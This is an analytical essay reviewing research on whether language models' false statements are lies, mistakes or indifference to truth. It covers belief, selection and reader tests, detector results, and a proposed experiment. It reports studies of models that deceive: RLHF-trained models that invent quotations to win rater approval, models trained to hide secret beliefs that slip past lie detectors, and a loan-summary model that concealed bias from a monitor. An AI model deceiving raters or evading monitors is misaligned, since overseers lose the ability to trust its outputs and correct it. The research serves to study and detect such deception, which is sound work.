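Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train a model to answer questions about passages. The trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics and the names of economists. A student who did the same in an essay would be lying about his sources. But nobody had told the model to deceive, its input probably included only the start of the passage, and it may have had no settled view of which answer was right. Whether its answer was a lie or a mistake depends on how we define a lie.

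If belief is what matters, we can use the belief test, which is whether the model represents its answer as false. If purpose matters more, a model's purposes are hard to establish, but we can find out what its training or instructions favoured. The selection test is therefore whether they favoured the answer because it misleads people. The reader test uses only the text. A speaker can make a mistake about anything they don't know, while a careful liar puts the falsehood where the listener is unlikely to check. By this test, the text is closer to a lie if its flaws are where a careful liar would put them.

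A careful human lie passes all three tests, and an ordinary human mistake normally fails them all. False AI answers are less consistent.

| | Instructed lie | Hallucination | Trained-in persuasive falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief test:** does the model represent the answer as false? | Usually, if it answers correctly when asked neutrally | Often not, because it has no settled answer | Sometimes: the shop assistant had the facts, while the reading model mostly lacked them |
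| **Selection test:** did training or instructions favour the answer because it misleads? | Yes, because the instruction asked for a falsehood | No | Yes, because a wrong answer earned approval only by fooling the rater |
| **Reader test:** are the flaws where readers won't look? | Only if the model takes care to hide them | Only by chance | Often, because training removed flaws that raters noticed |

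### What models report about their false answers

The simplest way to apply the belief test is to ask the model. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked two questions after each answer, because a single confidence score could mix up belief and commitment. Reported belief, b, is how likely the model rates its answer to be true. Commitment, c, is how firmly the model reports it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true. For each question, the model picked one of ten categories, such as "almost certainly incorrect", which the researchers converted into numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. They then calculated the gap, c − b, which should be positive for someone defending a claim he disbelieves.

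The questions came from MASK and from DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios in which conflicting motives or outside pressure may lead a model to deceive. In the results below, the researchers did not tell the models to give false answers. A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, read each question, the tested model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer, and flagged the tested model's answer if it found clear evidence of an attempt to mislead. Qwen and GLM are language models from two Chinese companies.

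| Model and questions | Flagged: b | Flagged: c | Flagged: gap | Unflagged: b | Unflagged: c | Unflagged: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.35 | 0.56 | +0.21 | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.25 | 0.46 | +0.21 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.58 | 0.61 | +0.03 | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.26 | 0.57 | +0.31 | 0.75 | 0.64 | −0.11 |

In every row, the gap is positive for flagged answers and negative for unflagged ones. The models were less committed to flagged answers than to unflagged ones, but their belief in them was lower by a larger margin. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, though only weakly on DeceptionBench. The paper's main text says that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also showed it, but the appendix treats the results for that model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as inconclusive because both produced too few usable flagged answers.

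The first conversation does not fully explain the low belief. When the researchers showed Qwen and GLM their answers again in a new conversation, without the reasoning or the earlier reports, average belief ranged from 0.16 to 0.56 for the flagged answers and from 0.77 to 0.81 for the unflagged ones.

However, the labelling method makes the result less surprising. GPT-5-Nano could read the reasoning, where a model sometimes writes explicitly that it is about to mislead someone. A model that has written this will naturally report low belief in its answer. GPT-5-Nano was also told not to flag ordinary errors, so the unflagged group mixes correct answers with honest errors. The comparison therefore can't show what b looks like when a model is sincerely wrong. The labels matched human judgments well, but some are debatable, since three other models agreed with GPT-5-Nano on only 70% to 82% of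 a sample of 600 answers.

A low b is also compatible with a bluff. A random guess at somebody's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that described such a guess accurately would pick the lowest category of belief, just as it would for a lie. A liar, unlike a bluffer, has a different answer in mind, but b doesn't measure that.

Asad and colleagues next tested whether training could change the gap. They trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples in which the desired response to an ethical dilemma was the unethical option. The examples contained no statements about confidence and no instructions to deceive. They then compared Qwen's answers before and after this training, using only questions where GPT-5-Nano had flagged both answers. Commitment rose by 0.098 on DeceptionBench and 0.106 on MASK, while belief hardly changed. The share of these answers with a commitment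 of 0.85 or more rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK.

On the belief test, this looks like lying. The retrained model was more likely to defend answers that it still rated as unlikely to be true. When given a definition of deception, it also identified 95% to 99% of its own deceptive answers. But a liar has to know that a statement is false when making it, and recognising this on rereading isn't enough. The researchers could recover a signal of deception from the model's internal numbers, but they found no evidence that the signal was active while the model was writing.

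### When training changes the belief

Other training had the opposite effect on reported belief. Asad and colleagues also tested models from Liars' Bench that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Without the trigger, the models answered correctly at least 90% of the time. With female names as the trigger, Google's Gemma reported an average belief of 0.844 in its false answers, and Qwen reported 0.866. The Qwen version's reported belief distinguished its false answers from its correct ones no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5.

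Two ways of applying the belief test classify these models' false answers differently. Judged by the models' own reports, the answers were mistakes. Under the MASK rule, which takes a model's neutral answer as its belief, they would probably count as lies, because the models' neutral answers were correct and their triggered answers contradicted them.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, avoid this conflict by counting a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. They give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which could give that same answer for three different reasons. It might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might have come to believe that the sky is green. Or it might have learned to produce the words "the sky is green" after certain questions,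 without any sense that they are false.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For several families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One group wrote that the models it had trained to underperform on purpose "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Another model, which was supposed to secretly believe that its user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations.

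Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning. One model secretly took its user to be female. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was a woman and chose feminine endings. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information, although its reasoning contradicted this. This mismatch between the model's behaviour and its words is much better evidence of a lie than a low number on a questionnaire. The models with a secret belief about the user's gender also acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases outside the training data, depending on which version of Qwen they were built from.

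The researchers then tested lie detectors on these models and compared the results with those for lies that came from prompts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements accepted. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Trained lies with a verified belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the model's internals during its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
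| Probe of the model's internals when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. Training only partly explains the drop in the other scores, since two of the detectors also did badly when a prompt gave a model the secret about its user's gender. The probe that used the question "did you lie?" did well on the prompted version and worse on the trained one, so its results are the clearest sign that training itself made the lies harder to detect.

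These results weaken the argument that a trained-in falsehood must be a mistake if a lie detector doesn't flag it, because the detectors missed many statements that the models apparently knew to be false. This is another reason not to conclude from the failed probe that Wen and colleagues' model believed its programs were correct.

### Lies that turn out to be slips

Researchers also mistake honest errors for lies. In the Anthropic study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) identified possible lies in much the same way as MASK. When they had GPT-5 review the cases with full information about the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of these were cases where a model seemed to have abandoned its answer to please the user. A model that isn't sure may change its answer at random, but the original labels counted every change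 towards the user's opinion as a lie, including those that would have happened without it.

In another of their settings, the researchers used examples to teach models that a star marked the correct option, then put the star beside a wrong one. When asked how best to record data on the size, number and weight of fish, a model chose the starred option, "a graph", instead of the correct "a chart". It explained that a graph suits comparisons of measurements and did not mention the star. The researchers had labelled such explanations as lies, but they later suggested that the model may have had no access to the cause of its choice. If so, it made up a plausible reason, as people sometimes do, without concealing anything.

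A persuasive argument written after RLHF could have come about the same way. The reading model chose an answer and then argued for it. If it had no access to what produced the choice, the argument misrepresented the model's reasons without contradicting any belief it had about them. Invented quotations are harder to excuse, because a model given the start of the passage could have checked them against that part.

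None of these experiments used RLHF on human approval. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate unethical choices, and the other models learned from examples of false answers or secretive behaviour. Raters' approval doesn't show the model that an answer was false, so there is less reason for it to learn that it is saying something untrue. Liang and colleagues' shop experiment is closer to that case. By the belief test, the assistant's false claims look like lies where they contradicted the information it had, and more like bluffs where it had none.

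### Indifference to truth

Bluffs fit neither category well, and some philosophers think the same is true of everything a chatbot says. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that chatbots' false statements are neither lies nor hallucinations but "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. Bullshit need not do either, and may even be true, but the speaker hides what he is up to.

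Hicks and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't care about truth, and that its makers designed it to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose. They think chatbots clearly meet at least one of these definitions. The soft version is the safer claim, because Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) say in *Correction* that they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all.

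The soft version describes the three invented birthdays for Adam Kalai quite well, but it describes the correct answers equally well. If a chatbot is indifferent to truth whatever it says, the label can't separate its false statements from its true ones or explain why RLHF would make the false ones more persuasive. There is also evidence that models keep some track of the truth. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better than readers did.

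Liang and colleagues deal with this by treating indifference as a matter of degree. They compare a model's estimated belief in each statement with whether it goes on to claim that the statement is true. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. If claims follow beliefs, r is near 1 and the index near 0. A model that systematically says the opposite of what it believes has an r near −1, so its index is also near 0. The sign of r separates this liar from an honest speaker. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. An honest mistake, in which the model faithfully reports a false belief, doesn't raise the index.

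In the simulated shop, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues interpret this as growing indifference to truth.

An invented example shows a problem with that interpretation. Four salesmen each describe 20 products. Each salesman thinks that ten of the products each have a 90% chance of having a certain feature, and that the other ten each have a 10% chance.

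| Salesman | Claims the feature for products he thinks have it | Claims it for products he thinks lack it | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says the opposite | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Wants to make a sale | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The last salesman tells eight lies, since he says what he thinks is false so that customers will believe it. His index is high only because he lies in one direction and tells the truth when it helps him. Few real liars behave like the second salesman. The trained shop assistant behaved much like the last salesman, claiming the feature almost always when a product had it and usually when it didn't. A rise in the index could therefore mean more indifference or more ordinary, self-serving lying.

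Frankfurt's defenders could reply that this salesman is a bullshitter too, because he would make most of his claims whatever the facts were. They may be right, but a statement can be both bullshit and a lie, so calling it bullshit doesn't settle whether it is a lie. The category is most useful where the model had no settled answer, as with the birthdays. Where the model had the right information and said otherwise, "lie" better describes its relation to the facts, if we are willing to speak of a model's beliefs. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, whom Liang and colleagues cite, are not willing to do so. They also call chatbots' output bullshit, but because of what the designers intended.

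### What the training rewarded

The selection test gives a clearer result because it doesn't depend on what the model believes. When answers are graded for correctness, a guess scores only if it is right, so a hallucination misleads people only as a side effect. In RLHF, a wrong answer can be rewarded because it fools the rater.

The model isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. The stick insect is at the bottom because its body fools predators whatever the insect does. Next is the opossum, which plays dead by instinct when threatened. The top level is for deceivers like the poker player, who bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe.

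Their example of a dog shows why the levels are hard to tell apart. The dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a trick.

Smith and colleagues discuss a language model in a similar position. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications, and the training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitoring program penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't detect. Smith and colleagues think the model probably acquired a reflex rather than planned to hide its bias. They say the same of models that learn to sound convincing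 to a program that grades them.

A model trained on human approval may well have acquired the same kind of reflex, and the test with the sceptical owner suggests how to check. Researchers could tell the model that its next rater is an expert with the whole passage and plenty of time. If the model then stopped inventing quotations, it would seem to be taking account of what its reader could find out, as a liar does. If it kept inventing them, the habit would be more like the dog's reflex. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues included this step in their experiments.

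The answer might still be ambiguous. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because we have a good idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are unsure of both what it believes and what it wants. The model might also give fewer quotations only because it took the mention of an expert as an instruction to be careful.

### How the answer looks to a reader

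A rater can't see the model's beliefs or its training, so the reader test matters most to him. Asad and colleagues have some evidence on it. They showed students pairs of answers to the same question, both flagged as deceptive, and asked which was more likely to influence their own thinking or decisions. One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from the version trained on unethical choices. Excluding ties, the students chose the answer with the higher reported commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons, which the paper reports as 78%.

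The 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 89%, so the preference is probably real. But most of the judgments were about ethical dilemmas, not facts a rater could check. The retrained model's answers may also have differed in other ways that made them more appealing. Both answers in every pair were deceptive, so the experiment shows that some deceptive answers are more persuasive than others, but not how they compare with honest errors.

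In a separate task, readers rated how confident answers sounded. The answers they considered deceptive sounded slightly less confident on average, scoring 7.4 out of 10 compared with 7.9 for those they considered non-deceptive, so confidence was not a sign of deception. However, these readers could also see the model's reasoning, which may have influenced which answers they called deceptive.

The location of the flaws reveals more than the tone. In the cinema-ticket problem, the faults left in the program after RLHF were ones that the evaluator's five tests missed. An honest programmer's bugs don't usually avoid the tests a colleague is going to try. A liar's story, though, tends to hold up where he expects questions, because he prepares those parts.

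A false answer can resemble a prepared lie even if the model knows nothing about the rater and has no belief that the answer contradicts, because thousands of approvals and rejections can train the model to produce answers that pass the rater's checks. The program that passed the evaluator's five tests may have been a mistake on the model's part, but for the evaluator trying to detect the error, it was closer to a lie.

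## Whether raters catch lies or mistakes more often

Whether a trained-in falsehood counts as a lie or a mistake matters little in practice to raters unless they catch one kind more often than the other. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to show the same raters both deliberate and accidental flaws. Two teams at OpenAI did something close to this, in 2022 and 2024, while testing whether AI criticism helps people find flaws. Their models are long out of date, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but how each team chose its flaws still matters for making the comparison.

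### Flaws planted in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked readers to list every fault they could find in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The readers could consult the text and had no time limit. A language model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, each producing one honest summary and one with a flaw they tried to make hard to detect. Half of the readers worked alone, and the other half saw eight criticisms suggested by the model.

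| Summary | What counted as a success | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person to mislead | Finding the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Written by the model | Making any criticism at all | 54% | 78% |

The two rows measure different things, so they don't show that natural flaws are twice as easy to find as planted ones. In the first row, a reader had to find one particular flaw that its author had tried to hide. In the second, pointing out any omission was enough, and most of the model's suggested criticisms were about omissions. Nobody knew how many flaws the model's summaries contained, so the 54% isn't the share of flaws that readers caught.

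We can still put a loose upper limit on the catch rate. If at least 78% of the model's summaries had a real fault, readers without help criticised at most 54/78, or 69%, of the faulty ones. The limit would be higher if fewer than 78% were faulty. But some of the criticisms were wrong. The people who wrote the misleading summaries accepted only 71% to 73% of readers' criticisms of those summaries.

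The 27% figure is more reliable, with a standard error of five percentage points. Readers who had the text and plenty of time missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws. This shows that deliberately hidden flaws are hard to find, but not that they are harder to find than accidental ones. Accidental flaws might well be harder to find in later models than in those of 2022, because readers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the summaries from the most capable models tested, compared with less than 15% for the weakest.

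### Planted bugs and bugs that people had already caught

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, made a more direct comparison using two sets of programs that ChatGPT had written, one with bugs that contractors had inserted and one with ChatGPT's own bugs. Reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience, typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals.

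The planted bugs were harder. McAleese and colleagues had other contractors judge whether a review was complete, meaning it left out no clear and serious problem, and reviews of the natural bugs met that standard more often.

However, McAleese and colleagues had chosen the two sets in ways that pushed the result in this direction. The natural set included only programs in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem, so it left out every bug that rater had missed. For the other set, they asked the contractors who planted bugs to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They acknowledge both differences.

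An invented example shows how large the combined bias could be. Suppose that half of all bugs are easy and half are hard. Any reader, human or AI, has an 80% chance of catching an easy bug and a 20% chance of catching a hard one. Then the two methods of selection give these results, even though both start from the same pool of bugs:

| Bugs in the set | Share that are easy | Share a new reader catches |
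|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 50% | 50% |
| Only those that one reader has already caught | 80% | 68% |
| Only those that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts | 33% | 40% |

The second row follows a general rule. If p is the chance that a reader catches a given bug, then

catch rate among bugs already caught once = (average of p²) / (average of p)

This is always at least as high as the average of p, and it is higher whenever some bugs are harder than others. In the third row, an easy bug survives the critic 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the time, while a hard one survives 99% of the time. Selection alone therefore produces a gap of 28 percentage points between natural and planted bugs. The real gap might also have had another cause, but the experiment can't separate that cause from selection.

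McAleese and colleagues also found natural errors that people tend to miss. They ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to programming. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The natural set in the main comparison would have excluded such errors.

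In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair without running either. They did worse as the programming problems became harder. The researchers could generate many programs and collect natural failures that people struggled to tell from working programs. So how hard a model's mistakes are to catch depends heavily on which mistakes researchers collect.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the reviewers caught fewer planted bugs than the AI critics did. The most important is that the reviewers made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to catch. None of these reasons involves whether the person who inserted the bug meant to deceive. This fits better with the view that raters check facts than with the view that they look for signs of dishonesty.

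Later studies of raters do not compare requested falsehoods with natural mistakes under the same conditions, because each presented only one kind of error. In their main experiments, Nahar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues asked models for false material, while Palod and colleagues used a model's own errors.

### Advisers who argue for a wrong answer

How often people catch an instructed lie is easier to measure. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer, from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used for their reading task. The judges could not read the story. An adviser who could read it argued for one of the two answers, chosen at random. Judges could question the adviser for as many rounds as they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their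 score. The adviser could quote short extracts, and the software highlighted for the judge those that really came from the story.

The advisers were either people or GPT-4. Of the 19 people who took part as advisers and judges, 12 belonged to New York University's debating team. The judges caught dishonest human advisers 60% of the time and dishonest GPT-4 advisers 87% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the correct answer, the judges were right only 74% of the time.

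Judges did better with a lying GPT-4 than with an honest one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer when it lied clumsily or let slip a good argument for the other side. When GPT-4 was honest, judges had no such signal and remained in doubt. Michael and colleagues also suggest that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar. The 87% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often judges would catch lies by current models.

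Even the 60% is well above the 47% in Bond and DePaulo's review. Questioning may have helped. It made little difference in Belot and van de Ven's card experiment, but there the truth was private and the buyer had nothing to check. A judge of the science-fiction stories could ask for a quotation and compare it with the adviser's claim. Junger and colleagues also note in their review that people detect deception better when they have more context or background knowledge.

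The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. When human advisers misled the judges, 52% of the errors involved a judge who failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. These advisers didn't have to invent anything, because they could quote real sentences and leave out the key evidence.

The judges were usually right but often overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored them on the probabilities they gave, so a confident mistake lowered their score much more than a hesitant one. After penalties for extra rounds, the average judge would have scored better by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start and stopping there. This was true with both human advisers and GPT-4. A developer who used such judgments to train a model would therefore include some wrong verdicts that the judges had marked as nearly certain.

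Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with stronger AI advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. They did worse when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, and their most common error was again failing to elicit the key quotations.

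This study also tested something close to training on approval. Before each turn, the adviser generated several arguments, up to 32 in some versions, and another model picked the one a judge would probably find most persuasive. The advisers' training didn't change. With more arguments to choose from, the advisers persuaded the judge more often and the judge's accuracy fell, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that earlier RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve on wrong ones.

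This supports the view that selecting for approval makes falsehoods harder to catch. However, the judge in this part of the study was a language model, and the falsehoods were lies the adviser had been told to tell. The effect also depended on the adviser having no opponent. When two AI advisers argued for opposite answers, choosing the more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate. Human judges of these debates were right 88% of the time. Debate gives the judge more facts to check, because an opponent who has read the story can quote what a dishonest adviser leaves out.

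AI judges also became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the genuine quotations and left only the arguments, because advisers could lie more easily. Judges who saw only the quotations did better than those who saw both. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters had no software marking which of the model's quotations were real.

The two lines of research also overlap, which makes lies and mistakes harder to separate. Wen and colleagues first taught their reading model to imitate answers and arguments from the study by Michael and colleagues. They then trained one of their two reward models on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues. In both of those studies, many of the arguments were written under instructions to defend an answer known to be wrong. Unless Wen and colleagues removed these arguments, their model may have learned some of its persuasive habits from them.

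### The results on one scale

Catch rates alone can't tell us which falsehoods are hardest to detect, because a judge who rejects everything catches every lie. Comparing d' avoids this problem. For the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, who caught 47% of lies and doubted 39% of truths, it is

d' = z(47%) − z(39%) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

The review's own average of 0.24 is slightly higher because Bond and DePaulo calculated d' within studies before averaging.

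The table applies the same formula to lies and AI errors. For human advisers, the share of honest advice rejected is an estimate that assumes honest and dishonest advisers were equally common. Judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time with dishonest advisers, so they would have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones.

| What people judged | What they could check | Caught | True or right ones rejected | d' |
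|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lies (Bond and DePaulo) | Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.20 |
| Lies by human advisers (Michael and colleagues) | Genuine quotations and the adviser's replies | 60% | About 12% | About 1.4 |
| Lies by GPT-4 as adviser (Michael and colleagues) | Genuine quotations and the adviser's replies | 87% | 26% | 1.77 |
| Requested AI falsehoods (Kim and colleagues) | Their own knowledge | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
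| Requested AI falsehoods (Kim and colleagues) | Web sources, if they opened them | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| A model's own errors in maths and science (Palod and colleagues) | Their own knowledge | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |

Scores for detecting lies range from 0.20 to 1.77, a spread much larger than the gap between ordinary human lies and the natural errors in the bottom row. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, who also judged models' own errors with little to check them against, scored between 0.32 and 0.37. On these figures, lies are not consistently easier or harder to catch than mistakes, and detection seems to depend more on what the judge could check.

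The comparison is rough because the topics and people differed between studies. For example, the negative value in Kim and colleagues' study reflects their choice of misleading questions, so it doesn't show that requested falsehoods are always harder to catch than natural ones.

The approval-trained errors are missing from the table because Wen and colleagues don't directly report how often evaluators rejected correct answers. Only the catch rates can be worked out from their false approval rates. In the reading task, catch rates fell from 59.0% to 34.9% with the task-specific reward model and from 53.3% to 29.8% with the general one. In programming, they fell from 70.4% to 52.1%.

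These figures don't show whether programs are easier to judge than arguments about a passage, because the programmers may have been more skilled or more inclined to reject answers. Comparisons between errors and lies have the same problem. A judge who catches 34.9% of errors has a d' of 0.45 if he rejects 20% of right answers, but −0.39 if he rejects half of them.

We can't reliably calculate the answer from the other results either. For the reading task with the general reward model, the earlier calculation gave a rise of about 2 percentage points in approval of right answers. If we use the false approval rates and the share of wrong verdicts instead, and assume that half of the answers were right, the rise is almost 9 points. The two estimates differ partly because the false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both times, while the other figures cover all questions.

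Overall accuracy at least sets a limit. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, a judge with a given d' is most accurate when he leans towards neither verdict. A judge who is right more than half of the time must therefore have

d' ≥ 2 × z(accuracy)

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 78% of the time, which gives a d' of at least 1.5. In the reading task with the general reward model, evaluators' accuracy fell from 59.2% to 51.8%, so the minimum d' fell from 0.47 to 0.09. With the task-specific reward model, accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, so d' went from at least 0.36 to at most −0.43. The second figure is a maximum because accuracy was below 50%.

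Before RLHF, evaluators probably told right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than people tell lies from truths. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, they did worse. This is the best available evidence that the errors of a model trained for approval are harder to catch than ordinary lies, but this model had usually seen only the start of the passage. The same calculation doesn't work for the programming task, because the share of correct programs may have been far from half.

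### An experiment that would answer the question

A better experiment would keep the false statement the same and vary only how it came about. Questions with two possible answers make this possible, because there is only one way to get each question wrong. Researchers could take a language model and a set of stories, and collect three kinds of argument for each wrong answer:

- An instructed lie comes from a model that has read the whole story and gives the right answer when asked neutrally, but then follows an instruction to argue for the wrong one.
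- A natural error comes from the same model when its copy of the story lacks the deciding passage. It chooses the wrong answer without any instruction to do so.
- An approval-trained error comes from a version of the model that also lacks the deciding passage, but has first gone through RLHF with real raters' verdicts.

Many of the natural errors would be bluffs, because the model would have no settled view of the answer. To get strictly honest errors, the researchers could give another copy of the model an edited story in which the wrong answer is true, so that the copy would be reporting what it had read.

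Each version of the model should also supply arguments for right answers. Training may make these more persuasive too, so the researchers can't calculate a version's d' without knowing how often raters reject its right answers. Half of the arguments should be for right answers, and the raters should know this.

Matching errors for difficulty is hard. Researchers can use the same stories and questions for every kind of error and set a word limit, as Khan and colleagues did. But discarding errors because people find them too easy or too hard would remove the difference the researchers want to measure, or create one where none exists, as may have happened with the planted bugs.

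Raters should not know which version of the model wrote an argument, and no rater should see the same story twice. Half should see only the question and the argument, and the other half should also have the full story and enough time to search it. All raters should give a probability instead of a yes or no, so that researchers can separate skill from caution. The software should record whether raters open the story.

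The four positions predict different results.

| Position | Argument only | Argument and full story |
|---|---|---|
| Human lie detection is the baseline | d' is about 0.2 for all three kinds | Little improvement, if raters still judge mainly by impression |
| AI errors lack the cues that lies give off | d' is close to 0 for natural errors and slightly higher for lies | Lies keep their small advantage |
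| Raters check facts, not sincerity | d' is close to 0 for all three kinds, because raters have nothing to check | d' rises sharply, by a similar amount for each kind |
| Training on approval produces a third kind of falsehood | Raters catch approval-trained errors least often, and d' is lowest for them | Approval-trained errors remain hardest if the raters used in training also had the story |

Testing the second position requires one more set of arguments, because a model told to lie may do so without any signs of strain. If raters caught instructed AI lies no more often than natural AI errors, a defender of the position could reply that neither contained any cues. A proper test would also include lies written by people, like the misleading summaries of Saunders and colleagues. If the position is right, raters should catch these human lies slightly more often than the AI errors.

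Testing the first two positions against each other would also require many raters. If losing every cue lowers the catch rate from 47% to 43%, researchers would need about 2,400 verdicts on each kind of error for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rate fell to 27%, they would need only about 90. Both figures assume independent verdicts and would be higher if each rater judged several arguments. For comparison, the study by Michael and colleagues included 96 sessions with human advisers, about half of them dishonest.

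The third and fourth positions could both be partly right. The full story might help raters catch every kind of error, even if approval-trained errors remained the hardest to catch. To help separate the two effects, a final group of raters could use a check that the raters in training did not have, such as software that marks genuine quotations. If the trained model had learned to exploit the earlier raters' habits, the new check should raise the catch rate more for its errors than for natural ones.
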